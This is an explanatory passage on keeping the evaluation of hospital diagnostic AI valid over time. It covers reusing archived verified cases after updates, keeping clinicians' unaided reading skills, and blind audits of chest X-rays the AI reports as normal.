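A change rarely makes all the old evidence useless. Each verified case has three parts: the true diagnosis, the AI's answer and the clinician's answer. After a software update, the hospital can keep the true diagnoses and the clinicians' answers and replace only the AI's, which requires little more than computer time. After a year of AI use, it can keep the true diagnoses and, if the software is unchanged, the AI's answers, but it needs new answers from the clinicians. They should read cases they have not seen before or saw long enough ago to have forgotten.

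The hospital should drop archived cases that the vendor used to train the new version, because the AI may do unusually well on them. It should add recent cases each year so that the archive resembles current patients. If the hospital cannot run the new version on old cases, it can treat the old results as if they came from only a small number of cases, as in partial pooling, so that new evidence soon outweighs them.

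Clinicians should keep reading some cases unaided in every task and subgroup, including those where the AI is better. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In biopsy reading, a second read allows both the practice and the audits while patients still get the AI's help. A department could randomly select a tenth of cases for this, with a larger share from tasks where pathologists now rely on the AI most.

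If the AI reports some cases alone, clinicians no longer read those cases, so they can't catch its mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. They should not know what the AI concluded, because a radiologist who knows that the AI called every X-ray normal will look less carefully. Mixing in archived X-rays with known disease would keep the radiologists from assuming that every X-ray is normal and give them practice at finding disease.
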